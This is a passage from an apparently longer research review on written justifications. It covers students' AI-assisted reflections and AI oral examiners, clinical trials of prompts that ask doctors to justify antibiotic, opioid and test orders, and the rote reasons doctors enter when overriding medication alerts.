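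The suspected AI answers looked more thorough. On one question, their median length was 31 words, compared with 12 for the others, and they covered four themes instead of one. They also resembled one another more. But only 67% of the people who submitted them correctly answered a question that checked whether they had understood the survey, compared with 91% of the rest. A supervisor who took a long, well-organised reason as a sign of careful thought would often be wrong. A 50-word minimum could make matters worse, because it is much more than most people in this survey wrote on their own and a chatbot can easily supply it.

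When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, about 29% of participants still gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Another 14% or so had no typing record, perhaps because they had disabled the software that collected it. If pasting is banned, someone who doesn't want to write a reason can still type a rote one. Asking politely may work better with more cooperative people. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked to avoid AI for using it, but they flagged only four of the 50 they hadn't asked, so the difference could be due to chance.

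### Grading reasons and asking about them

If reasons are often thin or possibly AI-written, teachers could grade them on quality. *Integrity by Design for Ethical AI Use in CDIO Assessment* (Cunningham and Tanner, 2026) describes an Irish engineering course that did this with 15 students. After building a small machine to move objects, students submitted a reflection, usually as an audio recording, on how they had used AI. A lecturer graded the reflection on openness, critical thought, ethical awareness, plans for future use and authenticity, then multiplied that grade by the grade for the machine. A student with 80% for the machine and 65% for the reflection would receive 52%.

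Multiplying the machine's grade by the reflection score gives students a strong incentive to take the reflection seriously, but it also means that a few minutes of talking can greatly lower the grade for weeks of engineering. Of six students whose scores Cunningham and Tanner published, the weakest received 48% for the reflection, which would cut the grade for even a perfect machine to less than half. The course could instead require students who score below 50% on the reflection to redo it. Capping their final grade at 60% would have no effect if the multiplication stayed, because their grades would already be below 50%. If the cap replaced the multiplication for these students, they could end up with higher grades than students with better reflections. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether students made better decisions about AI advice. A student could also read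 an AI-written reflection aloud.

Answers to unexpected questions are harder to delegate. In response to their audit, Elkhodr and Gide added a short supervised step in which students defend their work. Students could explain their code live or rate the risks in a scenario they had not seen. An unseen scenario tests whether students know the subject, but it does not examine why they accepted or rejected anything in the original assignment.

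Students say that expecting such a test changes how they use AI. In Dickinson and Marshall's survey of 1,055 students in the UK, 38% said they sometimes submitted work they could not fully explain without going back to their sources. In the focus groups, a mathematics student said that an upcoming exam was a reason to study instead of letting AI do the assignment. A computing student with no exam had used AI to structure a whole assignment on "autopilot". A biomedical student said that before an exam they argued with the AI and had it quiz them, but for ordinary coursework they used it just to get the work finished.

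This fits the earlier research on accountability. But these are students' own accounts, and the mathematics and computing students differed in more than whether they had an exam. The biomedical student's comparison is more useful because it describes the same person in two situations, though it is still one person's account.

Oral examinations take a lot of staff time. In one introductory course, 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute examinations each. AI examiners could make oral examinations much cheaper. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes one used in a New York University course. The researchers built it after finding that many students who had handed in thoughtful work could not explain a single decision in it. The system questioned 73 students aloud about their own projects and a case from the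 course. Three language models then graded each transcript, and grading cost less than a dollar per student.

In the first of two classes, the models initially gave identical scores on a criterion only 29% of the time. This rose to 74% after each model received the others' assessments. This agreement doesn't show that the grades are right, since one model's mistake could have spread to the others.

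In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) had an AI system examine 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel on programs they had been allowed to write with AI assistance. In a typed exchange of up to 16 minutes, the system asked each student three questions about specific lines of their code and adjusted the difficulty based on their answers. Students took the exam in a room where they were recorded but not supervised.

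The scores for these answers were almost unrelated to the quality of the code (a correlation of −0.07) but moderately correlated with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). Good code was therefore a poor sign that a student could explain it. The correlation with grades is harder to interpret, because students with higher grades may understand their code better or may just write clearer answers under time pressure. Sarne and colleagues did not compare the scores with those of human examiners.

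Neither system included questions about why students had accepted or rejected particular AI suggestions, and neither study tested whether expecting the examination improved students' judgment of AI advice. Adding such questions would be a small change. Sarne and colleagues report AI costs of no more than $1.37 per sitting, so a university could afford to examine a random half of a class this way and compare how many planted errors each half had missed.

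## Doctors who must justify prescribing against guidance

The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment each wrote eight reasons in a single class. Some American doctors have had to give reasons during 18 months of ordinary work, though only when they went against guidance. Most of the prompts they saw were based on written guidelines rather than AI predictions. A fixed rule compares the doctor's order with details in the patient's record, such as age and diagnosis, and the prompt appears if the order conflicts with the guideline.

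These trials are still relevant to AI advice because the doctor is in much the same position as the loan officer. A computer recommends against something, and the doctor can follow the recommendation with no effort but must write a sentence to override it. The trials also have an advantage over the experiments with AI, because researchers randomly assigned whole clinics to have the prompt or not, then counted what hundreds of clinicians did with thousands of real patients.

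The main difference is how often the recommendation is wrong. The designers picked situations where they expected the guideline to be right for most patients, so most overrides were probably mistakes. A one-sided requirement should then help even if it deters good and bad overrides equally. The trials can therefore show whether doctors override less when they must give a reason, but not whether the requirement would help them notice an AI system's errors.

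### The antibiotic prompt

Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, such as colds and bronchitis, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Yet these infections account for 44% of antibiotic prescriptions in American outpatient care, according to *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013). Education, feedback and financial incentives had typically cut prescribing by only about 10%. The researchers suspected that many doctors already knew the guidelines, so they designed a prompt that would use social pressure instead of teaching. It called for an accountable justification, their term for a written reason that the doctor's colleagues can see.

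The prompt appears when a doctor orders an antibiotic and enters a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, such as a common cold, acute bronchitis or flu. It summarises the guideline and asks doctors who still want to prescribe to tick a box and type a reason in their own words. It warns that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can read it. If the doctor types nothing, the prescription still goes through, but the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" appears in the record. If the doctor cancels the order, neither a reason nor that sentence is recorded. The prompt does not appear for patients with certain other illnesses that make the guideline less likely to apply.

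So the doctor doesn't strictly have to give a reason. But the default sentence makes an empty box look bad, and the designers relied on that embarrassment instead of making the field compulsory.

Persell and colleagues expected the prompt to discourage prescribing by presenting it as a breach of a professional norm, exposing the doctor to colleagues' judgement, making not prescribing the default, and adding a small chore. None of these depends on the doctor realising anything new about the patient while typing. The doctor can also see from the guideline on the screen what the audience thinks, so the likely result is conformity, as in Tetlock's experiments. Conformity is harmless here as long as the guideline is right.

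### The main trial and what its control group did

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports an 18-month trial of the prompt and two other methods in 47 practices with 248 clinicians.

With suggested alternatives, a doctor who entered one of the diagnoses saw a list of other treatments and printable patient leaflets. With peer comparison, clinicians received regular emails about their own prescribing. Those with the lowest rates of unnecessary antibiotics learned they were top performers. Everyone else read, "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." Neither method involved writing a reason. Practices could receive any combination of the three methods or none, so the rows for the methods in this table overlap.

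| | Visits with an unnecessary antibiotic, at the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond that of the control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Unnecessary prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in practices with the justification prompt and by 11 points in control practices without it. The prompt therefore accounted for only about 7 points of the fall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 9. Prescribing may have fallen in the control practices because all the clinicians in the study had volunteered, had taken a short course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. A clinic that introduced the prompt without a comparison group would probably overestimate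 its effect.

Seven percentage points is still a large effect given how little unnecessary prescribing was left. If the rate at these practices had changed only as much as it did at the control practices, it would have ended at about 12%. It ended at about 5%, so the prompt seems to have prevented more than half of the unnecessary prescriptions that doctors would otherwise have written.

The trial doesn't show that asking for a reason works better than the other interventions. Peer comparison also had a clear effect, and the two estimates are too close to rank. The result for suggested alternatives could have been due to chance. A hospital choosing between asking for a reason and peer comparison might prefer peer comparison, because its emails take no time during a visit.

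*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), an earlier pilot, tested the same three methods on 28 clinicians in one Chicago clinic. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% of visits among clinicians who got the justification prompt, and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those who didn't. After adjustment for the other methods and each clinician's earlier prescribing, the prompt made almost no difference. A clinic without a control group could have wrongly credited the prompt with the large fall.

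The pilot can't show that the prompt is useless either. The clinicians wrote only 46 unnecessary prescriptions during the trial year, and the confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds of prescribing. Colleagues who share a clinic may also have talked about the prompts, which would make the groups more alike. Pilots can also suggest an effect that a larger trial doesn't find. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* is about milder tools for discouraging overtreatment of diabetes in older adults, such as a list with the recommended drug at the top. Adherence to the guideline rose by about 5 percentage points in two pilot clinics, but the full trial found no effect.

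Doctors could also avoid the box by changing the diagnosis. Antibiotics are sometimes appropriate for sinusitis, so a doctor who recorded sinusitis instead of a cold could prescribe them more easily. The prescribing figures would then improve while patients received the same drugs. Persell and colleagues looked for this in the Chicago pilot and found no sign of it. Any organisation that asks for reasons only in certain categories of case should still check whether fewer cases are being recorded in those categories.

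### After the prompts stopped

The researchers stopped all three methods after 18 months and tracked prescribing for another year, during which unnecessary prescribing rose again. By the end of that year, only the practices that had received peer comparison were still doing significantly better than the control practices, according to *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

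The researchers suggest that the emails had made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image, while the justification method depended on the prompts. Jeffrey Linder, one of the researchers, concluded that clinics might keep the methods permanently, according to Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017).

Doctors prescribed more antibiotics once they no longer had to justify them, which counts against the idea that people learn from writing reasons. If a year and a half of explaining their prescriptions had changed how they thought about them, some of the benefit should have lasted. A little may have, since the remaining difference could have been too small to detect. But the simplest explanation is that doctors had prescribed less because they found the justification box annoying and embarrassing.

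### Opioids, without the embarrassing sentence

Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, applied the method to opioid prescribing. Their trial covered 48 practices in three health systems in Pennsylvania and Utah. The 22,616 patients had new pain, such as a sore back or headache, and had not received an opioid in the past year. Opioids are rarely the right treatment for such patients.

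Doctors in every group, including the control group, saw an alert with a short guideline and links to other treatments when they entered an opioid prescription. In the justification group, doctors also had to type a reason, which would be visible in the record. A third group received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of other clinicians, and a fourth had both the justification requirement and the emails.

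The committees that oversee the health systems' record software asked the researchers not to add a note to the record when a doctor gave no justification. The researchers agreed, so doctors could leave the box empty without the embarrassment of such a note.

Doctors prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the control group, 3.6% in the justification group, 2.6% in the comparison group and 1.9% in the group with both. In the main analysis, the odds of a prescription were an estimated 26% lower with the justification requirement, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 54% reduction to an 18% increase (p = 0.20), so the result is inconclusive and does not rule out an effect.

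A simpler analysis gave almost the same estimate, a 21% reduction, and made the evidence appear strong (p = 0.002), but it wrongly treated all the patients as independent. Patients at the same practice tend to receive similar treatment, and some practices prescribed opioids to nobody while another prescribed them to 9.5% of patients. Because practices differed this much, the trial of 48 practices provided far less information than 22,616 independent patients would have.

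The trial also had little opioid prescribing to reduce. The researchers had expected about 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but only 3.1% did, probably because national and local campaigns were already discouraging the drugs. The control group also saw the guideline, so the trial measured only the effect of asking for a reason in addition to showing an alert.

Peer comparison again looked better, with 40% lower odds of a prescription (p = 0.03). But the estimated reduction was just as large in the months before the first email went out. Doctors may have changed their habits because they knew the emails were coming, or the practices in that group may have prescribed less from the start. Kraemer and colleagues had planned to adjust for each practice's earlier prescribing, but the data were incomplete or inaccurate.

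The missing default sentence may explain the weaker result, but the two trials also differed in the drug, the control group and the amount of prescribing left to prevent. An experiment could test the sentence's effect by giving every doctor the box and adding the sentence for half of them.

Across the four groups, doctors who saw the opioid alert went ahead with the prescription in 394 of 447 cases (88%) and opened the list of other treatments only 13 times. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the doctors had already considered other options and made up their minds. The 88% figure is weak evidence about the box's effect because it includes groups that had no box. It also excludes doctors who remembered the alert and never started the order.

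### Tests that older patients don't need

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest effect of these prompts since the antibiotic trial. The 18-month trial involved 371 clinicians at 60 practices in and around Chicago. It aimed to reduce blood tests for prostate cancer in men aged 76 and over, urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 and over, and overly aggressive drug treatment of diabetes in people aged 75 and over. The control practices received only a short course.

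Doctors who ordered either kind of test had to give a reason or have the record show that they gave none. The prostate alert, as Medical Xpress (2024) quotes it, told doctors that no guideline recommended the test, and that without a justification "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". The diabetes alert gave a warning but didn't ask for a reason.

| Annual rate per 100 eligible patients | Prompt practices, before and after | Control practices, before and after | Estimated effect |
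|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tests | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests without a recorded reason | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Diabetes overtreatment (no reason required) | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The control group improved a great deal in the antibiotic trial, but in this trial the control practices got worse, and the rise in their prostate testing accounts for most of the estimated effect. After statistical adjustment, testing barely changed in the practices with the prompt. The prompt seems to have held testing steady while it increased in the control practices. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed almost all of this effect.

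An error in the randomisation had put clinics that did more prostate testing in the prompt group. High rates tend to fall and low rates tend to rise even when nobody intervenes, so this imbalance could explain some of the change. It less plausibly explains why the prompt group ended up doing less testing than the other group.

The urine result is weaker because the two groups ended almost level, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the prompt group's higher starting rate. The measure also counted a test as unjustified if the record contained no relevant symptom or diagnosis, so a doctor could improve the figure by recording a symptom and ordering the same test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that the trial shows better documentation but not necessarily less testing. The rate of one common urine test among all older women fell by only about 1 per 100, which suggests that some of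 the improvement came from less testing but much of it came from better documentation.

The prompts that asked for a reason had larger effects than the diabetes alert, which didn't ask for one. This is only weak evidence that asking for a written reason helps, because not ordering a test is easier than changing the treatment of a patient who seems to be doing well. The test alerts also described harms, and the prostate alert included a statement that most of the doctors' colleagues rarely ordered the test. Persell and colleagues cite a trial in which similar alerts that only stated the recommendations did not significantly reduce testing. They also cite a study at a veterans' health system in Los Angeles in which a plain recommendation did reduce prostate testing, though the alert was not assigned at random.

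Prostate testing rose again in the year after the researchers switched the alerts off, while the difference in urine testing lasted, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). This pattern makes sense if the urine result was largely about documentation, because recording a symptom had stopped the alert from appearing and is a habit that a doctor can easily keep. The researchers recommend leaving such prompts in place, or showing them less often so that doctors don't tire of them.

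### What the doctors wrote

The 2022 paper *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examined 560 reasons that 50 clinicians in Chicago gave during three pilot studies in 2019. The clinicians were asked for a reason when they ordered opioids, drugs that are risky for older people, or the prostate and urine tests described above.

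The reasons averaged 29 characters, about the length of one doctor's entry, "acute pain, short course". They fell into three broad types. Many just named a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety". Others gave some context, for instance that the patient had already tried four other treatments or had taken the drug safely for years. The rest mentioned a conversation with the patient, sometimes in detail and sometimes with the single word "discussed". A common general-purpose entry was some version of "benefits outweigh risk", which could be written for any prescription and doesn't show whether a particular one was justified.

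A few entries were excellent. In one, a doctor ordered a prostate test for an older man who had bone pain and had refused follow-up of an earlier high result. The doctor wanted to rule out cancer that had spread. The entry makes clear why the usual advice against screening didn't apply.

Three physicians rated how appropriate each decision seemed from the reason alone. They rated 65% of the reasons "uncertain" and had to discuss 70% of them before agreeing on a rating. "Acute pain," for example, describes almost everyone who might receive a short course of opioids, including those who would do just as well on ibuprofen. The prescribing doctor might also have written a careful account elsewhere in the visit notes, which the physicians did not see, and seen no point in repeating it. A brief, vague reason is therefore poor evidence of either a good or a bad decision.

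Doctors entered a reason after 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the alerts about risky drugs and 21% of the alerts about tests, though some of the remaining alerts may have ended with a cancelled order. The default sentence may make the record more honest, because a doctor with nothing to say can leave the box empty instead of typing "pain" or a full stop to get past a compulsory field. But a more embarrassing default sentence gives doctors more reason to type something meaningless to avoid it.

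The researchers also found that the reasons could be used to correct the rule. Some doctors justified a urine test by writing that the patient had urinary symptoms, in which case the test was appropriate and the alert should not have appeared. The rule had missed the symptoms because nobody had entered them as a diagnosis. If several doctors give the same good reason, a hospital can change the rule so that the alert no longer appears in those cases. Reviewing doctors' reasons could be even more useful with an AI system, because it would reveal information that doctors have about their patients and the system lacks.

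### Why the box can work even when the reasons are poor

A prompt can reduce unnecessary prescribing even when the reasons doctors type are uninformative, because some doctors think of the box and decide against the antibiotic. They write nothing, so the reasons on file come only from orders that went ahead. By the estimate above, the antibiotic prompt prevented about seven unnecessary prescriptions in every 100 visits, more than half of the total, and about five still happened.

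The prompt may also have most of its effect before it appears, as doctors prescribe differently to avoid it. The 2022 paper suggests that a doctor who has already placed an order is unlikely to reverse it, but may decide differently about later patients. This is consistent with 88% of opioid orders going ahead after an alert, and with doctors returning to old habits once there were no more antibiotic prompts to avoid.

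Interviews with doctors suggest why having to justify an order might matter more as a deterrent than as a prompt to reflect. *Examining primary care physician rationale for not following geriatric choosing wisely recommendations* (Rowe, Brown and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 14 physicians who ordered more unneeded tests or treatments for older patients than most of their colleagues did. They generally knew the guidelines, but several said they would order a test they thought pointless if the patient insisted. Such doctors already believe the test is unnecessary. Having to justify it might give them a welcome excuse to refuse, or they might simply write that the patient wanted it.

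In the same interviews, few doctors brought up the harms of testing, and none mentioned that needless urine tests can lead to needless antibiotics. But when asked about harms directly, they tended to recognise them. "What harm could this test do to this patient?" might therefore be a better question for the box than "Why are you ordering this test?", because it would prompt doctors to consider harms. None of these trials compared the two questions.

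Requiring a reason may also deter doctors who have a good one, because they may decide that filling in the box isn't worth the trouble. This is a small worry with antibiotics for colds. For older women, the trial in Chicago found no increase in emergency visits for urinary infections or sepsis, which is some reassurance that doctors weren't skipping tests that mattered. But doctors can follow even a sensible recommendation too far. With the diabetes alert, which required no reason, slightly more patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled went on to develop high blood sugar, about 1 extra in every 200.

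Researchers could test whether the prompt mainly stops bad overrides by having experts read the full records of patients whose doctors overrode the guideline, including doctors who saw the prompt and doctors who didn't. If it does, a larger share of the overrides made with the prompt should be sound. Researchers can't tell this from the written reasons, because two-thirds of them were impossible to classify. The answer would matter more for an AI system that is wrong more often than a guideline about colds, because more of the overrides it prevented would have been useful.

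### When a machine-learning score decides who triggers the box

*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* (Gellad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current trial that adds AI to the method in the primary care practices of UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh. Gellad also worked on the 2022 opioid trial.

Every week, a machine-learning model uses diagnoses, prescriptions and other health-record data to estimate each eligible patient's risk of an opioid overdose over the next three months. It classifies a patient as high-risk if their score is above the 92.5th percentile of scores among the patients used to train it. Older methods use simple rules, such as whether the patient takes a high dose, and miss many people who later overdose.

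The trial assigned 181 practices to three groups. Doctors in one group work as usual. Doctors in another see a flag in the record of each high-risk patient. Doctors in the third see the flag and also get prompts, including a request for a reason when they do any of the following for a high-risk patient:

- start an opioid after a year without one
- prescribe more than the equivalent of 50 milligrams of morphine a day
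- prescribe an opioid together with a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that makes an overdose more likely

The model selects the patients, but the recommendations come from ordinary prescribing guidance, and nobody asks the doctor to agree or disagree with the risk score. The trial therefore tests whether AI can target a justification requirement at the cases where it matters most, not whether the requirement helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes. Better targeting could still give doctors less reason to fill in the justification boxes by rote, because they would see fewer of them, mostly for patients in real danger.

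Doctors can avoid these boxes fairly easily. They can dismiss the prompt for that visit or postpone it until later in the visit. If they dismiss it or enter nothing, it returns at the next visit where the same problem arises. If they enter a reason, it doesn't reappear for three months. This spares doctors from repeatedly explaining the same long-standing prescription, but it also gives them an incentive to type something like "chronic pain" when they would otherwise leave the box blank.

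The main outcome is a score from 0 to 3, with a point for each of three signs of safer prescribing after four months. One of them is a prescription for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. A separate prompt encourages doctors to order naloxone and doesn't ask for a written reason. When Gellad and colleagues worked out how many patients they needed, they assumed these results:

| Share of patients with each sign of safer prescribing | Usual care | Flag only | Flag and prompts |
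|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone prescription | 12% | 17.3% | 20.7% |
| No high opioid dose | 90% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| No overlap with a benzodiazepine | 94% | 94.7% | 95.3% |

About two-thirds of the improvement the investigators assumed between usual care and the full set of prompts would come from naloxone. The trial could therefore succeed on its main outcome even if asking for reasons had no effect. The separate results for doses and benzodiazepines will better show whether requiring a justification works, but few patients have either problem at the start, so the trial could easily miss a modest effect.

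The researchers finished enrolling the 798 patients for the main analysis in May 2025. They had to shorten the main follow-up from six months to four because the record system changed. They began analysing the data in January 2026 and expect results by mid-2027.

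## Medication alerts and what clinicians enter in the reason box

The antibiotic and opioid prompts covered a few situations in which the doctor was probably making a mistake. Ordinary prescribing software, which uses fixed rules rather than AI, warns about thousands of situations, and many of its warnings are irrelevant. It often prompts clinicians for a reason too, so hospitals hold millions of reasons entered during everyday work.

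### How an alert works and how often doctors override it

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with about 5,000 rules for drug interactions, used in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. If a combination is life-threatening, the doctor must stop one of the drugs before continuing. If the risk is minor, a note appears without interrupting the doctor. If the risk is serious but not life-threatening, the doctor can cancel the order without giving a reason, or override the alert by choosing a reason from a short menu.

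*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists four purposes for collecting doctors' reasons for overriding an alert. A reason can document the doctor's thinking in case of a lawsuit, save the pharmacist a phone call, make the doctor reconsider, or help the hospital improve its alerts.

In a study of ten American sites, doctors overrode 91% of 3.1 million drug-interaction alerts in 2016. The override rates were 93% and 90% at the two sites that always required a reason, and about 90% across the other eight. This comparison is rough because hospitals differ in many ways, but it gives no sign that having to choose a reason deterred doctors from overriding alerts.

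High override rates can be harmless if the alerts are poor. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. Experts in those studies judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. Alerts can improve prescribing even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a later review, found a benefit in 8 of 13 randomised trials, though only three of the trials reported on patients' health.

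### Four million overrides in Riyadh

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two and a half years of alerts at two Saudi hospitals. The software produced 4.4 million alerts, more than three for every drug ordered for an inpatient, and doctors overrode 95.2% of them. About 80% of the alerts warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make up one dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, could set off several of these warnings.

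To override an alert, doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, after which they could type one.

| Recorded reason | Overridden alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| "Physician clinical judgement" | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Other menu choices | 228,032 | 5.4% |
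| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The most common reason records only that a doctor overrode the alert. The second was a menu option for giving no reason, so doctors could meet the requirement without explaining the override. The third sounds more informative, but doctors chose it 329,606 times and overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so they must have chosen it for at least 19,510 alerts of other kinds.

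Alsaidan and colleagues classify 9,158 of the free-text entries as nonsense, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", and the other 4,376 as meaningful. These counts add up to 13,534, but the stated total is 13,461. The stated total is probably right, because adding it to the menu counts gives exactly the number of overridden alerts. If so, one of the two smaller counts is wrong, but the share of nonsense is still 67% or 68%. Doctors typed something meaningful for only about one override in a thousand, and some of those entries just cited a colleague's authority, such as "allowed by doctor".

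Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against the patients' records and judged 79% of them appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, so this percentage doesn't apply to all four million overrides. For alerts about newly recorded drug allergies, only 16 of 37 overrides were appropriate. Hospitals can't use empty reasons to identify the dangerous overrides.

### Whether doctors do what they say they will

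The Boston system had far fewer irrelevant alerts, because its managers had spent years removing unhelpful rules. Doctors overrode 60% of its interrupting drug-interaction alerts. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so their results describe heavy overriders more than typical doctors. They judged 158 of these overrides (32%) inappropriate, which makes them cases of underreliance, since the alert was right. Some of the 158 allowed drug combinations that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure.

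"Will monitor as recommended" was the most common reason, given for 43.9% of overrides. Prescribers typed an explanation for only 3.6%. For another 16.1%, they chose "Other" and left the box empty.

The researchers then searched the patients' records to see whether the doctors had done what they said, or whether the facts supported the reason.

| Reason given | Overrides checked | Supported by the record |
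|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |
| "Other", with nothing typed | 80 | 70 (88%) |

Doctors who promised to monitor the patient ordered the right test on time in only about a third of cases. Slight and colleagues had already judged all 121 of these overrides appropriate, so this failure is separate from the 32% above. A few tests done at other clinics might be missing from the records, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

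The notes contained a possible explanation for most of the overrides with empty reason boxes, even though an empty box looks worse than a promise. The reviewers used a looser standard for these, looking only for something that might justify the override, often an earlier prescription for both drugs. Even so, a supervisor who trusted the responsible-sounding reasons and investigated only the blanks would have missed most of the problem.

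The design of the software may explain many of the broken promises. Wright and colleagues note that choosing "will monitor" only records an intention, and the doctor must then order the test separately. Only one of their ten sites let doctors place the order by choosing a reason, and only for a few interactions. Some systems didn't let doctors use the alert to stop the drug the patient was already taking, so a doctor who agreed with the alert had to override it, promise to stop the drug and remember to do so later. Wright and colleagues recommend letting doctors take these actions inside the alert, which would also make it harder to promise an action without taking it.

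Doctors made similar promises when they overrode a more recent alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,243 alerts recommending treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors had to accept the recommendation, choose a reason for overriding it, or click "remind me next visit". They overrode 60% of the alerts and postponed 15%. In 650 of the 742 overrides, they chose a reason saying they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

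These answers were sensible because the alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before the visit had properly begun. Samal and colleagues interpret them as good clinical reasons to delay. The Boston results are a reason to check how often doctors followed through before counting these answers as good decisions. Doctors could postpone the alert without giving a reason, so some may also have postponed it to avoid giving one.

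The alert still seems to have changed treatment. Doctors who saw it ordered what it recommended for 49.9% of patients, compared with 34.6% in a randomised control group whose doctors saw no alert. Many of those orders came later, outside the alert. The trial didn't test the reason requirement separately from the rest of the design. Forcing doctors to respond also seems to have led to mistaken drug orders in four cases.

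### Menus and free text

Many doctors avoid typing a reason if they can. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied six American veterans' medical centres where doctors had to type a reason for overriding any alert classed as critical. The reason was blank for 53% of these overrides, perhaps because the software accepted a space or the Enter key. The researchers rated only 20% of the reasons useful to the pharmacist who had to approve the prescription.

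*Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* (Russ, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared a text box with a menu. Twenty prescribers used both in a simulation. They rated the menu design as more efficient and entered more reasons that were appropriate with it, by a median of three. But the menu design also changed when and where people entered the reason, and three prescribers at first thought they couldn't override the alert. A menu also makes reasons look appropriate almost automatically, because a designer wrote them, so the result doesn't show that the chosen reasons were true.

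Grizzle and colleagues had to sort 15,848 different typed reasons by hand, which a menu of reasons would have made unnecessary. But counts from different hospitals are comparable only if their menus are similar, and the ten sites in Wright and colleagues' study offered between 3 and 100 choices each. Wright's team grouped the choices into 12 categories, three of which made up 78% of the reasons given: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction didn't matter clinically, or the benefit outweighed the risk. However, one site supplied two-thirds of the data, so this result largely reflects that site's menu.

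Seven of the ten sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", usually because they used one list for every type of alert. Doctors chose such reasons 84,911 times, or about 4% of the time. Most of these look like careless clicks, though a few may have been sincere, since the researchers put "Will cancel the NSAID" (an NSAID is a type of painkiller) in this category. The true number of careless clicks is probably much higher, because, unlike gibberish typed into a text box, such as "Gjgfh", a careless click on "benefit outweighs risk" looks the same as a considered one.

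*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* covers about 101,000 allergy alerts from 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, and three stock reasons accounted for about 87% of the overrides. The most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", although the alerts were about allergies.

Doctors seem to give similar excuses with or without a menu. When the veterans' doctors did type a reason, they most often wrote that the patient was already taking the combination or that someone was monitoring the patient, which closely matches the popular menu choices. But a menu may lead some doctors to give a false reason where they would otherwise have given none. A doctor with no plan to monitor the patient might leave a text box empty but click "will monitor as recommended" when that is the easiest way to continue. A hospital could check this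 by removing that choice from half of its doctors' menus and comparing how many in each group order the monitoring test.

Wright and colleagues recommend a short menu written for each type of alert, with an optional comment. This would keep the menu quick to use and remove the absurd choices, but clinicians could still click the first plausible one.

### Why reasons become rote

A doctor might enter a rote justification because most alerts are irrelevant, because nobody will read it, or because the same alert has appeared many times before. The hospital could address the first cause by fixing its alert rules, the second by having someone read the reasons, and the third by asking for them less often. Total counts like those from Riyadh can't separate the causes, because a hospital with many irrelevant alerts also repeats them constantly and collects more reasons than anyone can read.

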